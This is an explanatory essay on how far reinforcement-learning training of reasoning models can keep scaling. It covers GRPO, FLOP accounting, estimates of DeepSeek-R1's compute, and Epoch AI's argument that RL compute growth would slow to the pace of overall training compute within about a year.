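# How far the training of reasoning models can keep scaling

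## How reasoning models are trained and how their compute is counted

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text, then give it problems with known answers and reinforce the ways of working that lead to correct ones. This second stage, called reasoning training, used little computing power at first, so developers could enlarge it very quickly. In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, published Josh You's essay *How far can reasoning models scale*. The essay argues that this rapid growth could not last. Within perhaps a year, reasoning training would use about as much computing power as the largest training runs of any kind, and after that it could grow only as fast as they did. The essay adds, more tentatively, that progress in reasoning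 models might slow at the same point. This is a separate claim, because a model can also improve without more computing power.

### Pretraining and the reinforcement learning loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. Every token in the training text provides such a correction. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built its reasoning model R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Ege Erdil's analysis for Epoch AI, *What went into training DeepSeek R1*.

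Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently, because the training program has no model text to copy. The model writes a whole solution, a grader marks it, and the mark decides which way the parameters move. A widely used version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a task, say a competition problem whose answer is a number.
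2. The current model attempts the task several times. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. (Papers call an attempt a rollout.)
3. A grader marks each attempt, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program compares each mark with the average of the group.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more probable and the text of below-average attempts less so.
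6. It draws new tasks, and the adjusted model makes the next attempts.

The comparison in step 4 has an exact form. If attempt $i$ receives the mark $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over all the attempts at that one task.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and three are correct. The average mark is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each correct attempt scores +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, so the update makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a solution that is sound for two pages and wrong only in the last line still gets −0.77 throughout. If only one of the eight attempts were correct, it would score +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

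If all eight attempts are right, each mark equals the average, every numerator is zero, and training does not favor any attempt over another. The same happens when all eight are wrong. The developer has used compute to generate the attempts, but the model learns nothing from them, and some training programs discard such groups, as the one in *Divergent Paths* (2026) does. A task is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Tasks that were very useful at the start of a run can be worthless by the end, and the developer then needs harder ones.

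GRPO also limits how far a single update can change the probability of an attempt, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Its main attraction when it appeared was that it needed fewer computing resources than the older method, PPO. PPO typically trains a second network of similar size to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each attempt's score with the group average.

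### From o1 to the models of 2026

OpenAI brought reasoning models to public attention when it announced o1 on September 12, 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, the company's conventional model, solved 12%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale reinforcement learning but gave few details about it.

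DeepSeek published a recipe for training reasoning models in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek made by applying GRPO directly to the pretrained V3. The model earned reward only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Although nobody had shown it how to check its work, its solutions grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. R1-Zero was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself on a small set of readable worked examples before the RL and trained it further afterward.

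The longer responses matter because earlier models made poor use of extra length. According to Epoch AI's primer on reasoning models, the original GPT-4 showed sharply diminishing returns when users prompted it to reason at greater length. Reinforcement learning produced models that reliably do better when they write more.

By 2026 the method was a standard part of model releases, and developers had also begun training models to control the length of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. An answer can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide. OpenAI has not published how it trains the levels, but *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) collects what other developers have disclosed about their methods. Thinking Machines Lab included the desired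 effort, a number between 0 and 1, in the instructions for each attempt by its model Inkling, and penalized every token written, more heavily at low effort. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, gave each training problem a token budget and, on simple checkable tasks, scored any answer that exceeded it −1, even a correct one. It trained nine specialist versions, one for each combination of three effort levels and three areas (general tasks, general agent work and coding), then combined them into one model.

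### Counting the compute

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The count depends on N, the number of active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. In many current models, this is a small share of the total. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

To generate a token, the model runs one forward pass through its N active parameters. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2N FLOP. Training on a token takes a forward pass plus a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives the usual approximation that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, or 4N FLOP, for a total of 6N.

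Pretraining uses existing text, so it takes only about 6N FLOPs per token, where N is the model's parameter count. In RL, the model has to generate the text first. One program generates the attempt at 2N per token, and another runs the finished text through the model again and trains on it at 6N. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts 8N for each token of an attempt.

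RL therefore needs more compute than pretraining for each piece of feedback. An 8,000-token attempt uses 64,000N FLOP and is marked only as right or wrong. The same compute would cover more than 10,000 tokens of pretraining, where the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token.

The 8N rule is a convention, and actual runs can use more or less compute per token. Running the reference copy of the model over every attempt adds another 2N, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N when a run includes one. Discarding groups of attempts that all received the same mark lowers the average, because the model generates those tokens but does not learn from them. In the agent training that *Divergent Paths* describes, generation took 89% of the FLOP, compared with the 25% implied by the 8N rule. That training averaged little more than 2N per token, counting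 both the text the agent read and the text it wrote.

DeepSeek's model is a useful check, partly because the best-known estimate of its RL compute, by Erdil, turned out to be wrong. Erdil assumed about 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 attempts per question, at an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt. That makes about 2 trillion tokens. Multiplying by 37 billion active parameters and by 8 gives about 6×10²³ FLOP. Erdil's 8 is made up differently from the one above. It includes 4N for generation, because V3's design makes long texts take more compute to write, and 4N for the backward pass. By the 6N rule, V3's pretraining took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, so the RL would have added roughly a fifth.

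The estimate's arithmetic is correct, but the number of attempts was a guess, which Epoch AI flagged as the largest uncertainty. DeepSeek has since disclosed that it trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That comes to 5.3 million attempts, whereas Erdil's assumptions imply more than 500 million. At 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt, the run generated about 20 to 40 billion tokens and used around 10²² FLOP. If every attempt had run to the maximum permitted length, the total would still have been only about 6×10²² FLOP.

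DeepSeek's hardware figures also suggest that the higher estimate, 6×10²³ FLOP, is too high. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the usual figure for 16-bit arithmetic, those hours could have delivered at most 3.6×10²³ FLOP, and large training runs tend to achieve only 30% to 40% of the maximum. Arithmetic at 8-bit precision would double the maximum, but the total would still fall short of the estimate at typical utilization. The RL behind R1-Zero thus probably used well under 1% of the pretraining compute. Josh You's forecast starts from the higher estimate, and a lower starting point leaves more room for growth.

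### Orders of magnitude and three ways to spend compute

Compute figures vary so widely that people compare them by ratio. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP are three orders of magnitude apart, or a factor of 1,000. A fourfold increase is about 0.6 orders of magnitude.

Charts of compute usually have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. OpenAI's charts for o1 plot AIME accuracy against compute in this way, and accuracy climbs fairly steadily. A casual reader can miss that steady gains on such a chart require compute to multiply at each step. If each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points, going from 40% to 60% takes a hundred times the compute, and nine tenths of the final amount is used for the last ten points.

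OpenAI presented two such charts for o1, one for compute spent on RL and one for compute spent while answering. Together with pretraining, that makes three quantities a developer can scale:

| | Approximate cost | How it grows | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 6N per token of text | larger models, more text | once per model |
| RL compute | 8N per token of an attempt | larger models, more tasks, more or longer attempts | once per model |
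| Inference-time compute | 2N per token written | larger models, longer or more numerous answers | at every use |

For a model of V3's size, generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 7×10¹⁴ FLOP, twenty times as much as a direct reply of 500 tokens. This is negligible compared with any training run, but it is repeated for every question from every user. The amount of reasoning has also grown quickly. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and systems built around the models of 2026 for days or weeks.

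The three quantities are linked. A larger model needs more compute for all of them, and longer attempts increase the compute needed for further RL and for every later answer. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped. One kind of compute can also substitute for another. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes, and Raschka points out that a smaller one at high effort sometimes matches a larger one at low effort. A higher benchmark score may therefore come from a bigger pretrained model, more RL or more tokens per answer, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

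## The argument that rapid growth would last about a year

Josh You's argument concerns only the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning, and most of it is arithmetic about growth rates. The reasoning in his essay for Epoch AI has six steps:

1. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, and released it four months later.
2. The compute used in the largest training runs of any kind grows about fourfold a year.
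3. Reasoning training is part of total training compute, so it cannot outgrow the total for long.
4. In early 2025 reasoning training was probably less than three orders of magnitude below the largest runs.
5. If the pace from o1 to o3 continued, reasoning compute would therefore catch up with the largest runs, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.
6. Progress in reasoning models may slow after that point too.

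A tenfold rise every four months is a thousandfold rise in a year. A developer can let one part of training grow that fast only while that part is small. If reasoning training takes 1% of a model's training compute, doubling it raises the total by only 1%. Once it takes half, the developer can double it within the same total only by giving up pretraining altogether, and any further growth has to come from more chips, faster chips or longer runs.

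The fourfold figure for the largest runs is a trend over several years, and later spending data look similar. In November 2026, on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Josh You put the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Those figures are in dollars and cover every use of compute, so they are only a rough guide to the size of training runs, but they are far below a thousandfold.

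The evidence for the tenfold figure is much weaker, because it comes from a single pair of models. Josh You counts four months from the full release of o1 in December 2024 to the release of o3 on April 16, 2025. But OpenAI had released an early version, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, seven months before o3. Release dates also depend on testing and product plans, so neither interval is a good measure of the time between the two training runs.

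### What OpenAI's charts measured

The claim that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1 comes from a chart in OpenAI's o3 launch video. The chart plots AIME accuracy against training compute on a logarithmic axis, and the final o3 sits one order of magnitude to the right of o1. The presenters did not explain which compute the axis included. The argument works only if it included just the compute for RL, not pretraining.

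Josh You gives two reasons to think the chart's axis shows RL compute rather than total compute. First, the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about ten thousand times less compute than o3, yet it scored around 25% on AIME. If the axis showed total compute, that version would have had almost no training, and such a model could hardly solve AIME problems. Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had fully pretrained, solved only 12%. Second, a total-compute axis would mean that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 on top of badly incomplete pretraining, which would be strange. If the axis shows RL compute, the points are successive stages of RL on a finished base model.

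The launch announcement supports this reading. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had retraced the scaling path of its earlier GPT models, this time in RL, and had increased training compute by another order of magnitude. News coverage was less specific. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, reported that o3 took about ten times as much computing power to train as o1. Most readers would take that to mean all of training, in which case OpenAI would have had to repeat everything, including pretraining, at ten times the scale within months.

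So the axis very probably shows reasoning compute, though Josh You points out that outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures it, which makes it less certain what the company includes.

### Where reasoning compute stood in early 2025

The charts give only ratios. Josh You needed an absolute figure to find out how far reasoning training was from the largest runs. OpenAI has not published one for o1 or o3, so he looked at other reasoning models whose developers had disclosed more.

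DeepSeek-R1 is the closest match to o1. According to Erdil's analysis for Epoch AI, o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both models' scores. Erdil estimated that R1's RL training used 6×10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million of chip time, and Josh You used this estimate as a baseline for o1.

Similar scores do not guarantee similar compute. Josh You thought o1 was probably the larger model because it cost more to run, in which case its RL would also have taken more compute. But the price gap is weak evidence of size. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens and DeepSeek $2.20, and Erdil attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's markup. It is also unclear which company trained more efficiently. DeepSeek had fewer chips and so more reason to use them efficiently, while OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

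DeepSeek later disclosed that R1 had cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported when *Nature* published the R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 147,000 hours on H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour: 101,000 for the experimental R1-Zero, 5,000 for making training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. If the chips achieved 30% of their maximum 16-bit speed, those hours come to about 1.6×10²³ FLOP, roughly a quarter of Erdil's estimate.

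An estimate based on the number of attempts R1-Zero made is even lower, around 10²² FLOP, so the chips did only a few percent of the arithmetic they were capable of. Erdil had considered utilization of about 5% during RL and judged it unrealistic, but it now looks about right, at least for this run.

Low utilization matters for the forecast because developers run out of chip time before they run out of theoretical FLOPs. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took 5.5% as many chip hours as V3's pretraining, which needed about 2.66 million. Chip hours are a better basis than the number of attempts for estimating how soon reasoning training would fill the available hardware.

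The figures for two other models were lower than Erdil's from the start. Nvidia used 140,000 H100 hours for the RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra. At 30% utilization that is 1.5×10²³ FLOP, which Josh You rounds to 10²³. Nvidia developed the model from Llama 3.1 405B, and the RL took less than 1% of the 4×10²⁵ FLOP used to pretrain that model. The RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less compute. It lasted 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. Josh You read the length of an attempt off a graph as about 10,000 tokens, which gives a total of about 460 million tokens. The model has 14 billion parameters, so at 6 FLOP per parameter per token the RL took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP. Using 8 FLOP, to count the generation of the attempts separately, gives about 5×10¹⁹.

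| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, early estimate | 6×10²³ | assumed number of attempts |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | about 1.6×10²³ | disclosed chip hours, 30% utilization |
| R1-Zero alone | about 10²² | disclosed number of attempts |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 1.5×10²³ | disclosed chip hours, 30% utilization |
| Phi-4-reasoning | about 4×10¹⁹ | disclosed attempts, approximate length |

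Phi-4-reasoning scored well for its size, but that doesn't show that good reasoning needs almost no RL. Before the RL, Microsoft had trained the model on worked solutions, many of them written by OpenAI's o3-mini. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, lets a new model copy habits that another developer paid to produce. The 4×10¹⁹ FLOP figure excludes the RL that made o3-mini able to write those solutions.

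The same is true of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, which learned from R1's solutions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives the Ultra model 66.4% after fine-tuning alone, compared with 71.5% for R1, its teacher. RL then raised the Ultra model to 76.0%. Imitation brought the model close to its teacher with little compute, but Nvidia needed RL to surpass it. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so the compute used to train these followers is weak evidence of what o1 or o3 required. These models also make "reasoning compute" harder to define, since one could reasonably count the fine-tuning or even the teacher's training. Josh You counts the RL because it is probably the main source of gains at the frontier, but says he is not too sure about it.

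The remaining clue came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He said companies were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. V3's pretraining took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP and cost $6 million. At that rate, $1 million buys about 5×10²³ FLOP, and hundreds of millions of dollars buy 10²⁶ or more.

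Amodei did not say whether $1 million was the cost of any actual model, and he could only guess at his competitors' spending. But he had Anthropic's own figures, and R1's $294,000 turned out to be between the two sums he named. His remark also contains most of the argument, since going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases, which would take one year at the pace from o1 to o3.

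### How long the gap would take to close

A short formula gives the time that reasoning compute would need to catch up. Let F be the compute of the largest training runs at the start, R the compute of reasoning training, and m the number of months in which reasoning compute rises tenfold. After t years there have been 12t/m tenfold rises, while the largest runs have grown by a factor of 4 to the power t. The two are equal when

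$$R \cdot 10^{12t/m} = F \cdot 4^{t}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(F/R)}{12/m - \log_{10} 4}$$

The fraction divides the gap, in orders of magnitude, by the number of orders of magnitude it shrinks each year.

If F is 10²⁶ FLOP, R is Erdil's 6×10²³ and m is 4, the gap is a factor of 167, or 2.22 orders of magnitude. Reasoning compute grows by three orders of magnitude a year and the largest runs by 0.60, so the gap shrinks by 2.40 a year and closes in 0.93 years. Josh You allowed for three to five months per tenfold rise, which gives 0.65 to 1.2 years. The table adds a column for seven months (the interval from o1-preview to o3) and rows for other starting points.

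| Reasoning compute at the start (FLOP) | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.88 years | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.70 |
| 6×10²³ | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| 6×10²⁴ | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.10 |

The 6×10²⁴ row addresses a small oddity in the original estimate. Josh You's projection starts near R1's level, but if we use R1's training compute as an estimate for o1's, and o3 used ten times as much as o1, the frontier of reasoning training was already at ten times R1's level in April 2025. Starting from 6×10²⁴ with m at 4, convergence takes only about half a year.

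DeepSeek's disclosure moves the estimate in the opposite direction. If o1 used as much compute as R1's chip hours suggest, o3 used about 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP and convergence would take nine months. If o1 used only the 10²² FLOP implied by R1-Zero's attempts, o3 used 10²³ FLOP and convergence would take 15 months. The two corrections largely cancel out, so the estimate remains about a year even though Erdil's figure was too high.

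The formula uses the logarithm of the starting point, so a tenfold error changes the gap by only one order of magnitude. At o3's pace, reasoning training grows by that much in four months, though closing that much of the gap takes five because the largest runs are growing too. The formula also uses the logarithm of F, which Josh You gives only as more than 10²⁶. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* names xAI's Grok 3 as one model above that level. If the largest runs were at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, convergence would come three and a half months later.

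The growth rate matters much more than the starting point. Changing m from four months to seven more than doubles the time to catch up, from any starting point. If reasoning compute rose tenfold only every 20 months, it would never catch up, because that is fourfold a year, the same rate as overall training compute. The forecast of "within a year" therefore depends most on the interval between two product releases, the input with the least evidence behind it.

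The formula gives the time until reasoning training alone uses as much compute as the largest runs, but a developer also has to pretrain the model. If pretraining keeps half of the total compute, the limit arrives about six weeks sooner. The result is also the longest the tenfold pace can last, and developers may well slow down before they reach the limit. If they do, reasoning compute would take longer to catch up, but the rapid growth would end earlier.

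The claim that growth in reasoning compute had to slow is therefore very solid. To avoid the slowdown, developers would have had to make their largest training runs grow hundreds of times faster than before, which they apparently did not expect to do. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated early that year that they could sustain their rate of RL scaling for one or two years at most.

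### What could slow the growth sooner

More chips don't help RL without suitable problems, and Josh You warned that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough of them. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 32 problems in each of 10,400 steps and went through its collection 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 problems. A year of growth at o3's pace would multiply compute by a thousand. A developer that kept the same model size and length of attempt, and used each problem no more than DeepSeek did, would then need about 200 million problems.

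No developer would scale up in exactly that way. Developers can use more compute on the same problems by training a larger model or by having it make longer or more attempts at each one. But repetition has a limit, since the model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves. A shortage of good problems could therefore stop reasoning compute from growing long before it used all the available hardware.

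The cost of research could also slow growth. The estimates above cover final training runs, but developers also have to find out which problems, graders and training methods work, often by running many experiments in parallel. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure, for example, excludes its preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. OpenAI's experiments were much larger. According to media reports cited by Epoch AI, they used most of the company's compute in 2024, more than final training runs and serving users.

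Pretraining also takes research compute, which the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest runs leaves out. Research overhead therefore weakens the comparison only if reasoning training needs more of it than pretraining does. If it needed so much that the final RL run could be at most a tenth the size of the largest pretraining run, the formula would put the limit five months earlier at o3's pace. Josh You expected the difference in overhead to shrink as the methods matured, but he had no data on it, and neither OpenAI nor the more open developers had published any.

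### From slower compute growth to slower progress

The last step of the argument, from compute to capability, is the weakest, and Josh You says only that progress "may" slow. His main evidence is that in OpenAI's charts and in DeepSeek's plot of R1-Zero's accuracy, scores on mathematics problems rise by roughly equal amounts each time training is multiplied by the same factor. If that pattern held and nothing else changed, convergence would slow gains from RL compute to one fifth of their earlier speed, because a tenfold increase takes four months at o3's pace and 20 months at fourfold growth a year.

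The curves are weak evidence for such a precise figure. Josh You knew of no rigorous scaling laws for reasoning training comparable to those for pretraining. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, so its curve combines the effects of more training and longer answers. The comparison of o3 with o1 has the same problem, because OpenAI raised inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude along with training compute, and both improved the scores.

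Longer thinking can be a large part of the gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, and that versions with larger token budgets tended to show larger gains. A developer that can no longer expand RL can still let its models think for longer, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that steady gains from longer thinking also require exponentially rising costs.

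A more serious objection, which Josh You raises himself, is that most of the progress in reasoning models up to May 2025 may have come from innovations in data or algorithms. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would remove only a minor cause of progress. In a social media thread about the essay, Epoch AI similarly said that rapid algorithmic improvements could continue, but that one factor behind the recent pace was unsustainable.

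Amodei's numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the slowdown better methods could offset. He guessed that efficiency improvements were worth about a fourfold increase in compute each year. If reasoning training improved at the same rate, compute and efficiency together would be worth 3.6 orders of magnitude a year before convergence and 1.2 afterward. Progress would slow to a third of its former speed instead of a fifth. To prevent any slowdown, methods would have to improve far faster than Amodei's guess. That was possible for a technique less than a year old, but nobody had measured how fast its methods were improving.

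Pretraining can also help. Erdil notes that RL works much better on a strong base model, because it can already solve some of the hard problems and so gets useful rewards from the start. A developer that improves its base model gets more out of each RL attempt, even if the number of attempts stops growing.

There is some evidence that reasoning training and the changes that came with it sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. The timing fits Josh You's view that compute was important, but RL compute, longer answers and better methods arrived together, so the timing can't show how much each contributed. Most of the measures also concern mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

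It was also unclear in 2025 how far the gains extend beyond those subjects. At the launch of o1-preview, OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred the model to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks. Matthew Barnett offered a possible explanation in another essay for Epoch AI. RL requires grading many attempts at low cost. A program can check a mathematical proof automatically, but judging an edited video takes an expert's time, and a robot may need several minutes for one attempt at loading a dishwasher. More RL compute could therefore keep improving models at proofs while doing little for most jobs. The Decoder, however, cites OpenAI's Deep Research, which uses a version of o3 to write reports, as a sign that the training carries over to some less structured work.

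Press coverage often omitted these qualifications. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) presents a possibility as a prediction in its headline, although the article quotes Josh You correctly. Some accounts also presented his figures for compute growth as performance gains, with reasoning models improving tenfold every few months and ordinary training delivering fourfold gains a year. o1 had already scored 74% on AIME, so no model could improve on that score tenfold.

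## How much compute reasoning training can use

The limit in Josh You's argument follows from a simple identity. Let C be the total compute of a training run and s the share of it that goes to RL, so that RL gets sC. A developer that holds C fixed and moves everything to RL raises RL compute from sC to C, a factor of 1/s. If the developer keeps a share p for pretraining, the most it can gain is a factor of (1 − p)/s. Over any period,

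$$\text{growth of RL compute} = \text{growth of } s \times \text{growth of } C$$

Because s can't exceed 1, its growth has to stop, and from then on RL compute grows only as fast as the total.

The table shows how much further reasoning training can scale, depending on its share of total training compute. The last column assumes that reasoning training compute grows at o3's pace, tenfold every four months, while total training compute grows fourfold a year.

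| RL share now | Largest possible gain | Gain if pretraining keeps half | Months until RL has half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100× | 50× | 8.5 |
| 5% | 20× | 10× | 5.0 |
| 10% | 10× | 5× | 3.5 |
| 25% | 4× | 2× | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2× | none | 0 |

In the top row, RL compute grows 133-fold in eight and a half months. Growth in total compute accounts for a factor of only 2.7. The remaining factor of 50 comes from the increase in RL's share of the total, which can't happen again.

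The identity treats each model as a separate run, but developers reuse pretrained models. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI paid for that pretraining once and could then use almost all the compute in each later run for RL. Reuse stops the two stages from competing for compute for a while, but C is still limited because an RL run can't be larger than the largest run the company is able and willing to pay for.

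### What developers have disclosed

Developers usually compare RL compute with pretraining compute rather than with the total. If RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining, its share of the two combined is r/(1 + r).

xAI gave the highest figure. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that the model had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which makes the share about one half. It also said that this was about ten times the RL compute of the reasoning version of Grok 3, which it had introduced five months earlier. That is a second example of the growth rate that Josh You had inferred from o1 and o3 alone. It also means that xAI had used up nearly all the room for reallocation two months after his essay appeared. If Grok 4's pretraining was at least as large as Grok 3's, its RL alone took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

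DeepSeek scaled up more slowly. R1's post-training used 5.5% as many chip hours as V3's pretraining, and in December 2025 DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. The true figure could be higher, and post-training includes some work other than RL. Still, if the figure was near 10%, the ratio had only about doubled in eleven months.

| Model | Date | Compared with pretraining | Share of total |
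|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% (chip hours, all post-training) | about 5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | spring 2025 | under 1% (FLOP) | under 1% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% (cost, all post-training) | over 9% |

These figures don't form a trend, because they come from companies with very different budgets and measure slightly different things. They show that one company with a great many chips reached the limit on schedule, while another made competitive models with a much smaller share.

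The 2026 disclosures cover more of what happens inside a company but don't isolate RL. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither category corresponds to a stage of training.

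More detailed reporting might not help either. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes audited disclosures that would count RL attempts as internal inference. Because that category would also include evaluations and the company's own coding agents, outsiders still couldn't calculate s.

### Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP

The most informative disclosure concerned C. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then clarified on Twitter that the figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post.

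Many of the best models of 2026 used less compute than Grok 3, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP more than a year earlier, in early 2025. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

"Most" leaves out some models, possibly the ones that matter most here. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Other companies may also train on a larger scale. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, gives GPT-6 Astra the highest estimate of any model, about 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is meant to cover all of training, since *Notable AI models* defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. But it is an outside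 estimate of the kind that Kaplan found too high for Claude, and about half of the notable models in the database have no figure.

The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the expectation that developers would soon spend hundreds of millions of dollars on single RL runs. DeepSeek paid roughly $6 million for V3's pretraining, which used 3×10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, 10²⁶ FLOP costs $200 million. If RL took half of that, as it did for Grok 4, it cost at most $100 million. Amodei's remarks in January 2025 had encouraged the expectation of larger sums, but he may have meant everything a company spends on RL, including experiments and several models a year. A single RL run for most Claude models seems to have cost less than hundreds of millions, unless chips do much less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. They often do, because of how they generate text.

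### What sets the total

Anthropic stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP even though it had enough chips to go higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of at least a million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a million of them at 40% utilization would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about three days. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which at the same utilization could have completed even the 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra in 16 days.

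No company would use its chips that way, because it also has customers to serve and experiments to run. But the limit is partly a choice, because Josh You compared RL with the largest training runs of any kind, and companies have some control over how large those runs are. A company that thought a much larger RL run worthwhile could take chips from other work. As with reallocation from pretraining, it could do this only once, and afterward its runs could grow only as fast as its stock of chips.

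The total stock of AI computing power depends first on how many chips the industry makes. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it.

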